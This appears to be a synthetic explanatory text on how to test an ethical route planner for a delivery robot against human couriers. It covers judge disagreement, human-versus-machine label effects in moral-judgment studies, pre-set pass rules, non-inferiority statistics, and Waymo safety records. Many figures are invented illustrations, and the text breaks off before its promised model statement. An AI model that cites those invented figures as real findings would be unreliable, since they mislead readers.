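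The study is still weak support for replacing moral judges with a model. The participants knew what the traveller wanted and had to apply it, whereas people judging cases involving an ambulance bay or a school gate disagree about what matters. The program had also selected trips that had a worthwhile trade-off, so the study provides little evidence about borderline cases. A simulated judge that always gives the majority's verdict also doesn't show how large or how angry the minority is.

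A sensible approach for now is to have a model screen thousands of routes and send people the ones it rejects, the borderline ones and a random sample of those it accepts. The random sample matters most, because without it nobody would discover which routes the model wrongly accepts. SEED-SET, the scenario-search program that relied on a language model's choices, could have benefited from such a check.

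### Reporting disagreement

Judges will often be divided, as they were over the jacket at the airport. Suppose 100 judges say whether each of three routes for the delivery robot is acceptable, then rate each route from 1 to 10.

| Route | Accept | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the school gate | 55% | 55 judges give 7, 45 give 1 | 4.30 |
| Along the canal | 55% | 55 judges give 6, 45 give 5 | 5.55 |
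| Through the car park | 0% | 70 judges give 4, 30 give 5 | 4.30 |

The school route and the car park have the same average rating, but more than half of the judges accept the school route and none accept the car park. The canal has the same acceptance rate as the school route, but the objections to it are mild, while nearly half of the judges strongly reject the school route. Testers should publish the full spread of ratings, because the average alone would hide the first difference and the acceptance rate alone would hide the second.

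Researchers should also report who objects. Suppose 40 of the 100 judges have children at the school, and only 5 of them accept the route past the gate, compared with 50 of the other 60. Then 55% of the judges accept the route, but most of those who do have no child at risk. "Most people accept this route" would be true, but a head teacher deciding whether to allow the robot would want to know that 35 of the 40 parents said no.

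Some disagreement comes from misunderstanding. If 20 of the 45 objectors write that children will be coming out of school, and the delivery is at eight in the evening, the testers should make the time clearer and ask a new group of judges. If the objectors write that robots with cameras shouldn't be near a school at any hour, a clearer description won't change their minds. Testers can also ask the same judges the same question a week later. If many of them change their answers, the split partly reflects uncertainty, and the testers shouldn't describe the judges as two groups with firm opposing views.

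Whether 55% is enough depends on the rule for passing, which the testers should have set beforehand. But the designers can use the result before anyone applies that rule. The canal route has as much support as the route past the school, and nobody strongly objects to it, so unless it is much slower, the robot could go that way.

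## Checking whether judges hold machines and people to different standards

Of the 100 judges, 55 accepted the delivery robot's route past the school gate, knowing that a robot had taken it. If the testers had told all 100 that a courier had taken it, 70 might have accepted it. A label effect is a change in the verdict on the same act caused by telling judges that a human or a machine did it. Unless testers measure this effect, they can't tell whether judges object to the route or to the robot.

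### Swapping the labels

Testers could hide the source of every route, but the people on the robot's street will know that it is a robot. A two-by-two design measures the label effect instead. The testers take some routes that couriers really made and some that the planner really made. They describe each route to one group of judges as a person's and to a separate group as a machine's. Here are some invented results, showing the share of judges who accept the routes:

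| Who really made the routes | Described as human | Described as machine |
|---|---|---|
| Couriers | 80% | 66% |
| Planner | 84% | 70% |

A tester who used only true labels would compare 80% with 70% and conclude that the planner's decisions were worse. But judges who received the same label preferred the planner's routes, whichever label it was. The two effects are:

route effect = ½ [(84 − 80) + (70 − 66)] = 4 points

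label effect = ½ [(66 − 80) + (70 − 84)] = −14 points

The planner gains 4 points for its routes and loses 14 for being a machine, which accounts for the 10-point gap.

In this example, the machine label lowers acceptance of both kinds of route by the same amount, but that may not always happen. Suppose 95% of judges accept the long way round the ambulance bay whoever takes it, but 40% accept a courier crossing the bay and only 15% accept a robot crossing it. The average label effect is −12.5 points, although the label has no effect on the long route and lowers acceptance of crossing the bay by 25 points. Testers should therefore look at each kind of decision separately, although this takes a lot of judges. With 100 in each of the four groups above, the margin of error is about 8 points for the average label effect and 17 points for a difference between two label effects, so the planner's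 4-point advantage could easily be chance.

Each judge should see only one label, because someone who sees both may guess the purpose of the test. Judges also have to believe the label, so testers should remove clues to the real source and ask judges afterwards who they thought made the route. Testers can add a group that sees no label to find out whether "machine" lowers approval or "human" raises it. Half the labels are false, so testers should tell the judges at the end who really made the routes.

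### The runaway mine train

Most experiments on this subject use written stories instead of routes from a real planner, and change who performs an act while keeping the act the same. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, reported two such online experiments with 316 participants in total. In the story, four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will hit a wall, killing them all. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot, depending on the version, is at a switch and can send the train down a side track, where it will kill one miner.

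Participants more strongly expected the robot than the repairman to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more if it didn't. They generally considered the sacrifice permissible for the repairman too, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing. If these results hold and a planner learns from human examples to hesitate, people would blame it for the decisions in which it acts most like a person.

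Later work supports the finding about blame better than the finding about what robots should do. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports three more studies in which people blamed robots more for inaction than for action, and the reverse for humans. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz moved the problem to a military setting. Across three studies, people appeared to apply the same norms to humans and machines but blamed them to different degrees. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) cite a 2025 paper by Malle and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion across thirteen studies. The distinctive difference was that people blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing.

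Chen and Xie ran the mine train story again with 1,002 American adults in August 2025. They found that 71.1% said it was permissible for the repairman to divert the train, and the same percentage said so of the robot. Slightly more people thought that the robot should divert it (78.7%) than thought the repairman should (73.1%), but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

### Two dilemmas and four questions

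Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, show that whether people judge a machine and a person differently can depend on the question they are asked. In their first experiment, 195 students read the trolley problem with either a railway worker or an artificial intelligence program at the switch. The story said whether the character had diverted the trolley, and the students rated the behaviour from 0 to 100 for morality, permissibility, wrongness and blame. They rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and more blameworthy (44 against 32), whether or not it had pulled the switch. The ratings for permissibility and wrongness didn't differ significantly.

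A tester would have found a label effect by asking about blame, but not by asking whether the act was permissible. After a standard correction for asking four questions, the difference in blame (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but the difference in morality (p = 0.033) would not.

Another 194 students read the footbridge version. They rated pushing the man less permissible (38) than leaving him alone (63), but their ratings of morality, permissibility and wrongness did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. The push may be so shocking that readers stop caring who did it. It is also hard to picture a computer program pushing anybody.

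In a third experiment, 236 students read both dilemmas. The researchers describe the results as consistent with the first two experiments, but some judgments of the trolley problem differed from those in the first. According to Hedrih (2023), in *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, the students considered the AI's behaviour less permissible than the human's but no less moral, whereas the first experiment had found it less moral but no less permissible. The AI received more blame than the human in both experiments.

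### Human drivers and self-driving cars

Psychologists at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf found a much more consistent label effect in driving scenarios. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023), participants saw sketches of unavoidable accidents in which a vehicle had either hit an obstacle, killing the person inside, or hit one, two or five pedestrians. They rated the action from 1 ("very reprehensible") to 6 ("very justifiable").

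In the first experiment, with 360 people, human drivers averaged 3.64 and self-driving cars 3.18. The second, with 755 people, added a car whose driving system was called Alina. These are some of its results:

| What happened | Human driver | Alina | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person inside died, one pedestrian lived | 3.79 | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| Person inside died, five pedestrians lived | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.71 |
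| One pedestrian died | 3.12 | 2.84 | 2.62 |
| Five pedestrians died | 2.47 | 2.08 | 1.91 |

The human driver scores about half a point higher than the unnamed car in every row. People preferred saving more lives whoever was driving, and the second experiment found no sign that they applied this principle more strictly to cars. The first experiment had found small differences of that kind, but they disappeared in the second experiment's larger sample.

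A difference of half a point can still move a judgment from one side of the scale's midpoint, 3.5, to the other. When the vehicle killed the person inside to save one pedestrian, the human driver's action fell on the justifiable side and the car's on the reprehensible side.

People may admire a driver who steers into the obstacle because he gives up his own life, whereas a car that does so gives up its passenger's. That doesn't explain the whole gap, though. A driver who hits the pedestrians saves himself at their expense, which ought to look worse than a car protecting its passenger, yet people still rated him half a point higher.

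### The Hiroshima study

In *Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?*, Caro-Burnett and Kaneko (2021) got a different result. Their 529 respondents came from social media and from universities in seven countries, including Bangladesh, Bolivia and Japan. Each respondent rated 15 decisions in which a driver had hit one group of pedestrians to save another, from one star (total disagreement with the driver) to five (total agreement). Some respondents rated human drivers and others rated AI drivers. The kinds of accident were the same on average, so a gap between the two sets of ratings would measure bias.

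The AI drivers averaged 0.10 stars more than the human ones, which was not a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval was roughly −0.1 to 0.3 stars, so a penalty like the one in Düsseldorf, which would be about 0.4 stars on this scale, is unlikely. The result was much the same without the respondents who failed a check for careless answers, which could have hidden a real gap. More than a third failed, either by giving three or more stars to a driver who hit the larger group or by answering too fast.

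A third group rated human drivers and then AI drivers in the same situations. They rated the AI drivers 0.10 stars lower, again not a significant difference. The researchers thought this arrangement almost forced people to show a bias, which is a good reason to show each judge only one label, human or AI.

At the end, respondents rated their agreement with a general statement. Some read that it is acceptable to allow experienced drivers to make ethical decisions, and others read the same about autonomous cars. Agreement was 0.66 stars lower for the cars. Respondents were less willing to let the AI decide, even though they rated its decisions as highly as a human's.

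Average agreement for the cars was about 3.0 stars, the middle of the scale, compared with about 3.7 for human drivers. This is milder than the description in Hiroshima University's *Researchers study society's readiness for AI ethical decision making*, which announced the journal version of the paper and says people do not want to allow AI to make such decisions. When the statement told people to give their personal opinion regardless of society's, agreement for the cars rose to about 3.3. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko conclude that people who answer a general question partly report what they think everyone else believes.

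In a second experiment, some people first learned that a fictional government had allowed AI to make these decisions, either directly or after a vote. On average, this raised ratings of AI drivers in Japan and the United States but lowered them in Bolivia and India. The researchers link this difference to trust in government. If they are right, putting a council logo on a robot might change the label effect.

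It isn't clear why the Düsseldorf and Hiroshima ratings disagree. The Hiroshima drivers chose between two groups of pedestrians, so they couldn't sacrifice or save themselves. The respondents also differed in age and country, and the instructions described the human driver as experienced. A tester can't apply a correction from either study to a delivery robot, so the four groups of judges have to see the robot's own scenarios.

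### Mentioning the programmers

Chen and Xie's experiment had two more versions of the mine train story. One added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In the other, participants judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

| What participants judged | Permissible | Should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman diverts the train | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot diverts the train | 71.1% | 78.7% |
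| Robot programmed by engineers diverts it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers program the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Permission for the robot fell by about 9 points, even though the extra sentence told people almost nothing new, since every robot has programmers. The evidence is moderate (p = 0.029 for that fall and p = 0.053 for the engineers), but it suggests that people's judgments depend on how the machine's role is described. Testers who write "the robot chose" in one test and "the robot followed its program" in the next may get different verdicts on the same route.

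Chen and Xie offer two explanations. One is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, and people may object to the policy more than to a single act. The other is that people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Some of the written reasons fit the second explanation: 12.4% of people who read about the programmed robot mainly objected that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% of those whose story didn't mention engineers. A language model sorted the reasons, and the researchers treat the results as tentative.

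The story didn't say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie suspect that people would judge explicit rules more strictly, because such rules look more deliberate. That would be a disadvantage for ethical planners, whose designers write down the rules and weights so that others can inspect them.

### Fairness and following rules

According to Chen and Xie, Kneer and Viehoff pointed out in 2025 that most people already favour saving the larger number in trolley problems, which leaves little room for them to judge humans and machines differently. Kneer and Viehoff did find a difference when the problem was how to share scarce resources. People more often thought the decision-maker should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit when it was an AI than when it was a human.

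Suppose a hospital robot has one batch of a drug that could help either five patients on one ward or three on another. Taking it to the five does the most good, but drawing lots gives each ward a chance. If Kneer and Viehoff's result applies here, more judges would want the robot to draw lots than would want a nurse to. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply want machines to maximise benefits, which the 2015 mine train experiments seemed to support.

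The machine's job also affects how people judge it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) distinguish making a moral decision from upholding a rule that others have already agreed on. For example, a clothing company might use AI to check its suppliers for forced labour, but not to decide whether forced labour is wrong. Across five studies, consumers evaluated AI more positively than humans in this role because they thought it lacked ulterior motives (a human inspector might want to please the sales department, for instance).

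The delivery robot upholds the hospital's rule if its planner has a hard constraint against entering the ambulance bay, but it makes a decision if the planner weighs a penalty for entering against the patient's need for insulin. Judges might therefore trust the first robot more, even when both take the long way round. However, the studies measured what people thought of an AI in a role, not whether they would accept a particular route. Researchers could test the limits of people's approval by asking about a robot that stays out of the bay while a patient is dying on the other side.

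### Whether a machine should meet the same standard

These experiments show how people judge machines, but not whether they should judge them that way. One position is that a decision should meet the same standard whoever makes it. A child is hurt as badly when a robot knocks them over as when a courier does. If judges reject a safe route only because a robot took it, following their verdict could mean choosing a more dangerous courier. The Düsseldorf results support this position, because calling the car Alina closed nearly half the gap with human drivers, and a name doesn't make killing a pedestrian more justifiable.

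The opposite position is that machines differ from people in morally important ways. People already accept a similar difference with animals, since they expect a guide dog not to bite but don't expect it to keep a promise. Machines also have different jobs from people, run in large numbers and can't be held accountable for what they do.

The argument from role is partly about circumstances. A driver has a split second to react, while a programmer has months to think and can ask for advice, so it is reasonable to forgive the driver for a mistake that the programmer should have prevented. Judges who do this could be applying one standard, "do what you reasonably can", to people with different amounts of time. They are applying a separate standard only if they would still demand more of the programmer when both had months to decide.

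The argument from numbers is stronger than it first appears because robots running the same planner share its faults, while couriers have different habits. Suppose each of 1,000 couriers has a 1% chance of habitually blocking fire exits. About 10 of them will do it. If a planner has a 1% chance of the same fault and runs on 1,000 robots, either all of them will block exits or none will. The expected number is 10 in both cases, but a city can cope with 10 blocked exits much better than with 1,000. This is a good reason to demand more certainty about the planner before it goes into use, but a weaker reason to think that one blocked exit is worse when a robot blocks it.

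Accountability is harder to settle. A courier who hurts someone can apologise, lose his job or go to court. In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022) asked people to make ethical decisions about drones in rescue and military missions with a human expert or an AI. Participants considered the human more morally trustworthy but the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's advice and decisions more often. They held the AI less responsible than the human expert and assigned part of the responsibility to its programmers and sellers. So people do hold someone responsible, and a law could make the company pay. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks only a person who can feel guilt should decide whom to endanger, and improving the robot's routes would not answer their objection.

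### When a human route is a suitable benchmark

Chen and Xie distinguish three possible standards: what a person should do, what a machine should do, and what designers should program a machine to do. Suppose a courier carrying insulin crosses an empty road against a red light at three in the morning. To find out whether a robot may do the same, the testers ask three separate groups of judges. The percentages are invented.

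| Standard | Question | Yes | Use of the courier's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| For people | Was it acceptable for the courier to cross? | 85% | A suitable benchmark if the robot must meet the same standard |
| For machines | Was it acceptable for the robot to cross? | 80% | Suitable only because judges accept it from a robot too |
| For designers | Is it acceptable to program robots to cross in this situation? | 45% | Unsuitable, although most judges accept what the courier did |

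A tester who thinks one standard applies to everyone can use the courier's route as a benchmark, once judges have accepted it. In the earlier example with four groups of judges, this tester would compare routes that had the same label and find the planner 4 points ahead. A tester who believes in a separate standard for machines would look at the 70% of judges who accepted the planner's routes when they were labeled as a machine's. The couriers' 80% wouldn't matter, because couriers don't have to meet that standard. Human routes would still show what is practical and what people are used to.

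The third standard complicates a comparison of routes the most, because a designer chooses for every night, not just one as a courier does. Testers could ask couriers what rule they would write for all robots, and some who cross on red themselves would probably tell the robots to wait. If the light changes after 40 seconds, waiting is likely to be acceptable under all three standards, though it would make the planner look less human.

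## Deciding whether the planner has passed

Before any judge sees a route, the testers should write down the rule for deciding whether the delivery robot is fit to go on the street and give a dated copy to someone outside the team. If they choose the rule after they see the results, they can usually find one that the planner meets. For example, the route past the school gate, which 55% of judges accepted, passes under a simple-majority rule but fails under a two-thirds rule.

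### What to fix before seeing the results

| What to fix | Example for the delivery robot | What testers could do if they left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Judges accept the planner's decisions nearly as often as couriers' decisions | Report a good score for human-likeness instead |
| Main measure | Share of scenarios in which the route is acceptable | Pick whichever of ten measures came out best |
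| Non-inferiority margin | The planner may score at most 10 points below the couriers | Set the margin just beyond the shortfall they found |
| Exclusions | Scenarios where the recording of either route failed | Drop the awkward scenarios |
| Serious violations | Driving into the path of an ambulance or towards a child | Call the violation a one-off |
| Split verdicts | Ten judges see each route, and at least seven must accept it | Choose the threshold that suits the planner |

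The rule for passing depends on what the testers want to claim. A difference in either direction counts against a claim that the planner is human-like, but only doing worse than a courier counts against a claim that its decisions are acceptable, because a robot that behaves better than a courier is still acceptable.

One serious violation should fail the planner whatever its average score, because otherwise 99 good deliveries could make up for driving at a child. The planner should fail even if a human courier did the same thing. The list of serious violations needs to be short and precise enough for two people to agree on whether one happened.

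The threshold for accepting a route when judges disagree can determine whether the planner passes, even if its routes stay the same. Suppose that in each of 20 scenarios, six out of ten judges accept the planner's route and nine out of ten accept the courier's. Under a simple majority, both routes are acceptable in all 20. If at least seven judges have to accept a route, the planner fails all 20 and the couriers fail none. Testers can also require a majority among the people at risk, which would have ruled out the robot's school route, since only 5 of the 40 parents accepted it.

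### A comparison of 100 pairs

Suppose the testers use 100 scenarios. In each one, they apply the seven-judge rule to one run of the planner and to the route of one randomly chosen courier.

| | Courier's route acceptable | Courier's route unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's route acceptable | 78 | 6 |
| Planner's route unacceptable | 12 | 4 |

The planner scores 78 + 6 = 84% and the couriers score 78 + 12 = 90%. Only the 18 scenarios with different verdicts affect the gap:

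difference = (6 − 12) / 100 = −6 points

standard error = √[(6 + 12) − (6 − 12)² / 100] / 100 = √17.64 / 100 = 4.2 points

95% interval ≈ −6 ± 1.96 × 4.2 = −14.2 to +2.2 points

The interval gives the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. If the planner and the couriers were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would happen about 24% of the time.

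A company could truthfully announce that its planner showed "no significant difference from human couriers" even though the planner might be 14 points worse. With 50 scenarios and the same proportions, the interval would be −17.6 to +5.6, so a tester who wants to find no significant difference can do so just by stopping early.

### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the planner is not unacceptably worse than the couriers. The testers agree beforehand on the largest shortfall they will tolerate, called the margin. Here the margin is 10 points, so the planner passes only if the whole interval lies above −10. The interval goes down to −14.2, so the planner fails. This means the test has not ruled out a shortfall of more than 10 points, but it has not shown one either, since the best estimate is a shortfall of 6.

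The planner might pass a larger test with the same scores. With 500 scenarios in the same proportions, the interval would be −9.7 to −2.3, so the planner would meet the margin even though it was clearly worse than the couriers. The testers would have to judge whether that is good enough, because it can't be determined statistically.

The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a new drug is not much less effective than an existing one. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) tells drug companies when to use such trials, how to choose the margin and how to test against it. It makes no recommendations for using them to evaluate a drug's safety, so it doesn't endorse applying the method to decisions that could hurt people. A draft guideline from the EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, does cover non-inferiority of risk profiles.

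Drug researchers usually base the margin on how much better the existing drug is than a placebo. Testers can likewise base it on how much better the couriers score than a planner that ignores ethics. If that planner scores 82% and the couriers score 90%, a margin of 10 points is too generous, because the planner that ignores ethics could pass. A margin of 3 or 4 points would at least require the planner being tested to keep at least half of the couriers' 8-point advantage.

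Without a margin, the test would require the planner to be better than people, because the whole interval would have to lie above zero. A planner exactly as good as the couriers would fail about 97% of the time. Some people will still object to any margin because they think a robot should never behave worse than a person. Requiring the planner to be better may be right for some tasks, and testers who adopt that standard should say so.

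Even with a 10-point margin, 100 scenarios are rather few. If the planner were truly as good as the couriers and the verdicts on their routes differed in 18% of scenarios, it would pass only about 65% of the time. With 200 scenarios, it would pass about 91% of the time. With a 5-point margin, it would need roughly 750 scenarios to have a 90% chance of passing.

### The 12 scenarios in which only the courier did well

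A courier took an acceptable route in each of these 12 scenarios, so the designers can't blame the situation, as they might in the four where neither route was acceptable. Someone should go through all 12 to find out whether the planner had the wrong information, lacked an action that the courier used, or gave something too little weight.

Inspecting the scenarios doesn't justify removing them. If the testers found reasons to drop just four of the 12, the interval would shrink to between −9.7 and +5.5, and the planner would pass.

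Sorting the scenarios by kind of situation may show a pattern in the planner's results. The testers should name the kinds beforehand, since dividing 100 scenarios in enough ways will produce a group with poor results by chance.

| Kind of situation | Scenarios | Planner acceptable | Courier acceptable | Only courier acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary streets | 60 | 57 | 54 | 1 |
| School entrances | 15 | 13 | 14 | 2 |
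| Roadworks | 15 | 12 | 13 | 2 |
| Ambulance access | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |

The planner is slightly better than the couriers on ordinary streets, but it makes an unacceptable decision in eight out of ten situations involving ambulance access. An average weighted by how often each situation occurs would hide this failure almost completely. If 97% of real deliveries involve only ordinary streets and each of the other kinds accounts for 1%, the planner's weighted score is 94% and the couriers' is 90%.

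The rule for passing needs a requirement for each kind of situation as well as one for the average. If the planner fails in only one kind of situation, the testers can approve it for the others, provided it can reliably recognise that situation and avoid it. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, has restricted its cars in this way. It limited freeway driving because its software might take a car into a closed construction zone at speed, and it tightened its weather limits because cars could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to separate recall notices from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

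### Judges are not scenarios

With ten judges for each route, the testers have 1,000 verdicts on the planner, but these cover only 100 situations and so are not 1,000 separate tests. Suppose the judges of each route were unanimous. Counting each verdict as a test would change the four numbers in the paired comparison to 780, 60, 120 and 40. The same calculation would then give an interval of −8.6 to −3.4, and the planner would pass the 10-point margin, even though the testers had learned nothing new about how it behaves.

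Judges usually disagree a little, so extra ones do add some information. A standard formula estimates how much:

effective number of verdicts = (scenarios × judges) / (1 + (judges − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two judges' verdicts on the same scenario. If ρ is 0.3, ten judges for each of 100 scenarios are worth about 270 independent verdicts. A hundred judges for each scenario are worth about 326, and no number of judges can bring the total above 333. After the first few judges, it is better to spend the money on new scenarios.

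The simplest remedy is to reduce the judges' answers to one verdict per route, as the seven-judge rule does. Scenarios can also be too alike. Testers who make 100 scenarios by changing the weather at five playgrounds have still tested only five playgrounds. If the same ten people judge every route, one unusually strict judge affects every result, so it is better to spread the work over a larger panel.

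### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose the designers fix the planner and it gets through 100 new, independent scenarios without a single unacceptable decision. If its true rate of unacceptable decisions is p, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.03:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A planner that makes no unacceptable decisions in the test could therefore still have a true rate of about 3%. For a fleet that makes 1,000 deliveries a day, that would be 30 unacceptable decisions a day. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of scenarios, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 scenarios with no unacceptable decisions, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

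The strength of the test depends on how many scenarios the planner could have failed. A robot can obstruct an ambulance only if one is present. If only ten of the 100 scenarios involved ambulances and the planner obstructed none of them, its true rate of obstructing ambulances could still be as high as 26%. Testers can easily lower this limit in simulation by running several hundred different ambulance scenarios, even if real robots meet ambulances once a month.

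### Where the 68% figure for robotaxis comes from

Robotaxis have the longest public record of any machine that shares the streets with people. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's crash rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

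Teoh and colleagues couldn't just count reports, because companies had to report scrapes that a human driver would ignore. By Waymo's count, 43% of its reported collisions involved a change in speed of less than 1 mph. The researchers instead read the description of each crash and decided whether a reasonable person would have called the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, involving several companies, met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the crashes that met it, in about 50 million miles, which gives the rate of 1.28 per million miles.

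This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than the average driver. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between about 60% and 76%, but even 60% is large. Human drivers don't report around half of all crashes, so the comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage. The figure doesn't show how Waymo compares with Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, or how safe other companies' cars are, since those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues have submitted the study to a journal.

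The average combines results that vary widely by city and type of crash. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, although the sample there was small. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

Testers should compare rates like these and not just the mix of crash types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which studies the mix, explains that a type of crash becomes a smaller share of the total when its rate falls by more than the overall rate. A type whose rate falls by less becomes a larger share. For example, being hit from behind makes up a larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, even though it happens to Waymo's cars less often per mile.

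### Conduct that doesn't cause a crash

A robotaxi that drives past a school bus while children are getting on doesn't add to the crash count unless it hits something. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes why Waymo's cars did this. Their software was supposed to keep them stopped while a school bus's red lights were flashing, but also to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

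Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions. Waymo changed the software so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying put. The two rules had conflicted before August without causing this behaviour, so a test of the earlier version would probably have missed it. A pass should therefore apply to only one version of the planner, and testers should repeat the test when any part of the system changes, even if the moral rules stay the same.

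Comparing the car with nearby drivers might not have exposed the problem either. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the software change. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. Four other vehicles went past the bus. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past too, followed by another vehicle.

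In a paired comparison, this would count as a scenario where neither route was acceptable, so it would not widen the gap between the planner and people. The rule therefore needs a list of serious violations that doesn't depend on what people do. The test also has to include the remote assistants if the real service uses them. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that companies should define what remote assistants may authorise, and show what a car does when police directions conflict with the usual traffic rules.

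NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the software change had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said every car had the change. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The regulator has also found a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, from July 2026, lists cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Delaying an ambulance can kill the patient, but crash statistics may not include the death.

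### Ten times safer and never worse

In June 2026 an American organisation founded by people who had lost relatives in traffic, or whose relatives had been seriously injured, proposed a rule that combines an average with a limit for each situation. Families for Safe Streets' *SAFETY FIRST, ALWAYS* calls it the Gain & Guard Rule. Before full commercial deployment, automated vehicles would have to meet two requirements:

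1. Gain: their rates of deaths, injuries and crashes are at least ten times lower than those of human drivers, averaged over all the conditions in which they may operate and weighted by how much they drive in each.
2. Guard: none of these rates is higher than the human rate in any single operating domain, meaning a set of conditions such as a type of road, an area or a kind of weather.

The second requirement would catch a vehicle like the delivery planner, which has a better weighted average than the couriers but fails around ambulances. The proposal also includes penalties for persistent illegal driving, such as passing school buses, even when nobody is hurt.

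In Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, the policy adviser Marco Conner defends the rule by arguing that human drivers are far too low a standard because they kill about 40,000 people a year on American roads. The main objection is that waiting can also lead to deaths. If a vehicle is twice as safe as a human driver, keeping it off the road until it is ten times as safe means accepting crashes it would have avoided. The proposal partly addresses this by letting companies run supervised pilots at lower safety levels, such as two or four times as safe as a human driver.

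Waymo would not yet pass the tenfold standard as published, which covers injury and crash rates as well as deaths. *Ten Times Safer* (2026), a Changing Lanes review by Andrew Miller, who contributed to the proposal, claims that at least one company has already reached the standard, but its own figures don't support that. Waymo reports 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, about a 17-fold reduction, but 82% fewer injury crashes, which is less than a sixfold reduction. The IIHS figure of 68% fewer crashes is only about a threefold reduction.

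Miller's criticism of the Guard requirement is stronger. Small domains have few crashes, so luck matters a lot. Suppose human drivers would have had five crashes over the miles a fleet drove in one domain. A fleet that is twice as safe would still have six or more about 4% of the time. Over ten such domains, it would look worse than people in at least one of them 35% of the time. A fleet that is ten times as safe would almost never look worse on crashes, but it could on deaths. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so showing that a fleet is no worse than people in a single domain would take about 300 million miles without a death, more than the roughly 220 million miles Waymo had driven in all its domains together.

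Miller suggests setting the list of domains and a minimum amount of data for each in advance, and judging each domain by more frequent events, including illegal driving that harms no one. Testers of an ethical planner can follow this advice more easily than a road regulator, because judges assess the planner's decisions, so the testers don't have to wait for anyone to get hurt.

### Common failures

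| Failure | How it shows in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Taking "no significant difference" to mean "as good as people" | The interval includes zero but extends below the margin | Report the interval and the margin, and run more scenarios |
| Counting every verdict as a separate test | The interval becomes much wider when testers analyse one verdict per scenario | Use one verdict per scenario, or a method that allows for shared scenarios and judges |
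| Hiding a bad situation in a good average | The scenarios that only people got right are mostly of one kind | Set a requirement for each kind of situation |
| Excluding scenarios after seeing the results | The planner passes only without the excluded scenarios | Fix the exclusions beforehand and publish both results |
| Comparing with people who behave badly | Many scenarios have no acceptable route from either side | Add a minimum acceptance rate and a list of serious violations |
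| Claiming safety from too few opportunities | There are no violations, but few scenarios where one was possible | Count the opportunities and add more |
| Tuning the planner on the test | It does much better on familiar scenarios than on sealed ones | Write new sealed scenarios |
| Joining up single choices from different people | The "human" routes include some that nobody took | Record complete routes |
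| Mixing up the route and the label | Verdicts change when testers swap the labels | Compare routes that have the same label |

### A model statement of results

For the 100 pairs, a statement that claims no more than the test supports could read like this:

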